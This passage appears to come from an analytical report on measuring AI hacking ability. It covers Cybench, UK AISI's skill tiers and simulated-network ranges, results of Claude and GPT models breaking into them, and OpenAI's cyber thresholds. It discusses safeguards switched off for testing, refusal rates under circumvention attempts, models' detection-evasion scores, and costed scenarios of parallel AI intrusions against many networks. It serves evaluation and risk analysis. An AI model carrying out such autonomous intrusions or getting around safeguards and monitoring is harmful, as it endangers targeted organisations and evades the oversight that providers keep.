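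Outsiders can't check Anthropic's forecasts for future models, which METR lists among the redacted material. The filing does not specify which models the forecasts cover, how much acceleration the company expects or when. If progress on the index falls back to 1.4 times the old rate next year, nobody outside the company will be able to tell whether its forecast was wrong. Anthropic could fix this by publishing the index score it expects its best model to reach by a given date, which would not reveal how it trains its models.

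## Tests of breaking into simulated company networks

Evaluators of hacking can test something much closer to the outcome they fear than evaluators of biological risk, who usually have to test a substitute such as a written answer or a harmless virus. Cyber evaluators can build an imitation company network, disconnect it from the internet, tell a model to take control of it and check whether it did. This has let cyber evaluation move from grades based on people to task standards.

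### Grades based on people

Many cyber tests use puzzles from capture-the-flag competitions, in which each puzzle hides a short piece of text that proves a team has solved it. Cybench, a benchmark that researchers at Stanford University published in 2024, took 40 puzzles from four competitions and graded each by its first solve time, the time the fastest team needed. The longest was 24 hours and 54 minutes. Without hints, the best models at the time solved only puzzles that the fastest team had finished within 11 minutes.

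The competitions had already recorded these times, so Cybench had a human baseline without hiring anyone. But the norm group was extreme, since each time came from the first team to solve the puzzle. If a typical team needs five hours for a puzzle and the fastest needs 40 minutes, Cybench counts it as a 40-minute task. Teams may also leave a puzzle until they have finished easier ones, which lengthens the first solve time without making the puzzle harder.

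The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, instead grades tasks by skill level. It has 95 narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The tiers include "apprentice" and "expert", and each task tests a single ability, such as finding a flaw in a program. UC Today reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed more than 85% of the apprentice tasks in April 2026, about the same as its main competitors. AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

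These labels describe who could do a task, not what they would gain by doing it. An apprentice might be able to take over a badly neglected network, while an expert-level puzzle may not resemble anything an attacker needs to do.

### Completing a whole intrusion

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, according to The Decoder. Its designers planted weaknesses that form a route through the machines, and the model starts with access to part of the network. A model passes only if it completes every step.

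In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to pass the test, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The average is informative because a partial intrusion, unlike a half-finished virus, can do harm. An intruder who stops at step 22 may already control several machines.

Scores on narrow tasks are a poor guide to results on the whole network. GPT-5.5 did slightly better than Mythos Preview on a set of expert tasks (71.4% compared with 68.6%) but completed The Last Ones in only two of ten attempts. One reason is that failures accumulate over a long chain, as in the earlier ten-step example, so a small difference in reliability per step can become a large difference in completion rates. If the 32 steps were independent and allowed no second tries, a model that completed each step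 96% of the time would finish 27% of its attempts, while one that completed each step 99% of the time would finish 72%.

AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for The Last Ones. A company can learn from this that the model did roughly two and a half days' skilled work, which a pass or fail result alone would not show. But the intruder gains the same control whether people would have needed two hours or 200. The estimate is also a poor guide to which tasks a model can manage. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to solve a puzzle that AISI thought might take an expert about 12 hours. That is about 70 times as fast, yet the same model usually failed on a network that was expected to take an expert less than twice as long as the puzzle. AISI also calculates cyber time horizons, which have the same problems as METR's.

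### A network without a planted route

On December 1, 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on a harder range. Zero Energy imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defense agency, helped review the design. The range has stronger defenses than The Last Ones and no planted route. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the models received only a goal, to gain administrative control of the research part of the network.

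| Network | Model | Complete intrusions |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (an industrial control system) | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
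| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI later reported GPT-5.5's result on The Last Ones as three of ten. A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy ended early because of an unrelated technical fault.

Narrow tasks would have been little help in predicting how the last three models differed. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 94% of individual challenges in simulated network attacks and GPT-6 Astra on 100%, but on Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol always failed and GPT-6 Astra always succeeded.

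GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on Zero Energy. A model with a true success rate of 78% would do that only about 5% of the time, so Astra's true rate on this network is probably higher. But because every run attacked the same network, even 100 more runs on it would not show how often the model could break into a different one.

AISI does not appear to have published an estimate of how long people would need for Zero Energy. Some news coverage contrasted the model's fastest run, a little over five hours, with the five months it took to build the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly objects that this compares an attacker with a builder. A human attempt would be useful mainly for checking whether the network is as well defended as its designers believe. If an ordinary security tester could take it over in an afternoon, the models' success would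 mean much less. AISI says Zero Energy is significantly harder than The Last Ones but cannot quantify the difference.

### How the result could overstate the danger

AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public models. This was the right way to measure ability, but the result doesn't show what a member of the public could do. OpenAI reports that, in its own tests of attempts to get around those safeguards, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A user who needs one forbidden answer can keep asking, but getting the model to work for 15 hours requires getting past the safeguards repeatedly while OpenAI monitors the account.

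Safeguards do not protect against people who can avoid them. OpenAI gives approved security professionals a version that refuses less often, although it still monitors them. The NCSC also expects open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove, to reach comparable ability during 2027, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The result with safeguards off may therefore be a better guide to the risk next year than to the current risk.

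The lack of defenders is a more serious limitation. Zero Energy had automated protection software, but nobody was watching for intruders or trying to remove them. Suppose, as an invented example, that a security team has a 10% chance each hour of noticing an intruder and shutting it out. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, and a run that long would go unnoticed about 20% of the time (0.9^15.4). Its 12 successes in 12 runs would fall to two or three. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and would go unnoticed only about 1% of the time. If the team's chance were 1% an hour, runs of these lengths would go unnoticed about 86% and 65% of the time, respectively. The same model could therefore look very dangerous or fairly harmless depending on who was defending the network.

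Even this calculation assumes that a model would work just as fast while trying to stay hidden. GPT-6 Astra had no reason to hide on Zero Energy, and hiding might have slowed it down. Irregular's tests of evading detection are also somewhat reassuring. Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at breaking in but apparently no better at hiding, scoring 52% on these tests to Sol's 51%. The NCSC also thinks companies could probably detect such attacks.

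However, detection helps only if somebody acts on it, and real security teams vary widely. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes authorised break-ins at two organisations by human testers from the US cyber defense agency. The testers gained extensive control at both, although one security team detected and contained the initial intrusion. The other noticed nothing. For an organisation like the second, a test without defenders may be quite realistic.

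A setup error also gave the models a head start. They had no login credentials, but they could reach internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing ones. AISI says they effectively started with a foothold in the network. The results therefore show what the models can do once inside, but are much weaker evidence that they could get inside unaided. The results are still relevant because a human attacker might supply the foothold, for example with a stolen password. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in its next version of the range.

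### How one network can understate it

Zero Energy was small and had no cloud services, real users or forgotten old systems. This gave the models less to search through but also removed many of the ways to break into an ordinary company. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are therefore weak evidence that it could not break into a real business. System B, in the earlier three-ability example, similarly failed on the usual route to an outcome that it could reach another way. The NCSC thinks it is possible, and perhaps likely, that the latest models could compromise some UK company networks, especially those that do not meet its basic security standards.

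The Astra models' success shows the same difficulty. Specialists had spent months designing and reviewing the network, but the models found a route through it that nobody had planned. If AISI had listed the possible routes in advance and tested the models on the skills each one required, it might have concluded that they could not break in.

Evaluators can also draw conclusions that a range cannot support. AISI has said that its earlier ranges lacked active defenders and defensive tools, so results from them could hardly settle whether a model can reliably attack hardened networks. Yet in April, Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reported that Mythos Preview could not.

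AISI calls its December findings "a floor, not a ceiling". Better supporting software, a larger budget or a person guiding the model might improve the results. GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, who could supply judgment when a model gets stuck.

### OpenAI's cyber thresholds

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework sets two capability thresholds for hacking. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do so by automating either whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities".

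Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach "Critical" in two ways. One is to produce, with no human intervention, working "zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many hardened critical systems in real use. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. The other is to "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when told only the general goal.

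Both thresholds mostly describe outcomes, such as an exploit that works or an operation that runs from start to finish, and neither mentions expert skill or a percentile. Some of the wording still depends on people. "Existing bottlenecks" are limits on what attackers can do now, including the shortage of skilled hackers, so "High" involves a comparison with attackers who lack the model. "Novel" means different from what people have already tried. The condition about human intervention limits how much help the model gets but does not require it to match any person's skill.

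AISI links its result to the second way of reaching "Critical". Given only a goal, both Astra models devised and carried out a new attack on a hardened network from beginning to end. They also did original security research, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI says this supports OpenAI's judgment that the models meet the threshold. The link is much more direct than the one between a virology test and a biological weapon, because the models did the kind of thing the threshold describes.

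The link between AISI's result and OpenAI's "Critical" threshold is weakest on the word "hardened". Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could threaten real systems but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This may not contradict AISI's result, since the two organisations tested different targets and may define "hardened" differently. But OpenAI's wording leaves unclear whether a hardened target must have people defending it. If it must, Zero Energy did not test the threshold. The wording also says "targets", while AISI tested only one and gave the model a head start. AISI's result alone would not establish that a model is at "Critical", though it makes the rating easier to defend.

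OpenAI did not wait for that result. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as "High", and before releasing Astra it said its preliminary tests could not rule out "Critical". In the November 17 system card, it stated that both GPT-6.2 models met that threshold. An intrusion test can help developers move from being unable to rule out an ability to finding that a model has it. In biology, developers have mostly been unable to make such a finding.

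### Cost, speed and number of attempts

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both took over Zero Energy in every completed run, but GPT-6.2 Astra did so at a median cost of $168, 61% less than GPT-6 Astra's $429, and in 64% less time. Pass rates on Zero Energy stopped distinguishing the best models the first time AISI used it, but cost and speed still distinguish them.

A model's cost can also be compared with a person's when nobody knows how long the person would need. If a skilled security tester charges $150 an hour, the $168 spent on the model would pay for 67 minutes of the tester's work. The model is cheaper unless the tester could take over Zero Energy within that time. An attacker would have other expenses, such as setting up the model and choosing targets, but these would have to be large to make the tester cheaper.

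The difference grows with the number of targets. If five experts each needed 40 hours to break into a network like Zero Energy, they would need 20 working weeks to break into 100 of them. One hundred copies of GPT-6.2 Astra could attack all 100 at once for about $17,000, and at AISI's median speed half would finish within 16 hours. If security teams stopped 80% of the attempts, 20 would still succeed. Computing capacity and OpenAI's monitoring, rather than a shortage of skilled staff, would limit such a campaign.

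Testers already routinely do runs in parallel. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested the model from November 10 to 13. At least half of the 12 runs took 15.4 hours or more and none took less than 5.3, so together they lasted at least 124 hours. Some of the runs must have overlapped, because four days have only 96 hours.

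Recent attacks suggest that cheaper and faster attempts matter even when the model does nothing new. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC had seen more of these attacks since September. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, and their tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked, but AI made them faster and more persistent and let them work on a larger scale at lower cost. An evaluator who asked only whether the models could do things skilled people can't would have found nothing to report. The NCSC gave no count of attacks, though, and part of the rise may come from organisations getting better at recognising AI's involvement.

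Defenders can use cheap attempts too, by having a model attack their own network and then fixing the weaknesses it finds. But *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) describes a post in which Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker loses little when an automated attempt goes wrong, whereas a company may lose a working system.

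A task standard for hacking should therefore include a budget, a time limit and a number of targets. For example, a model might meet the standard if, with $1,000 and two days for each network, it can take over at least five of 50 varied networks whose security teams are trying to stop it. Any pass mark is a matter of judgment, but readers could see what this one meant and argue for a different one.
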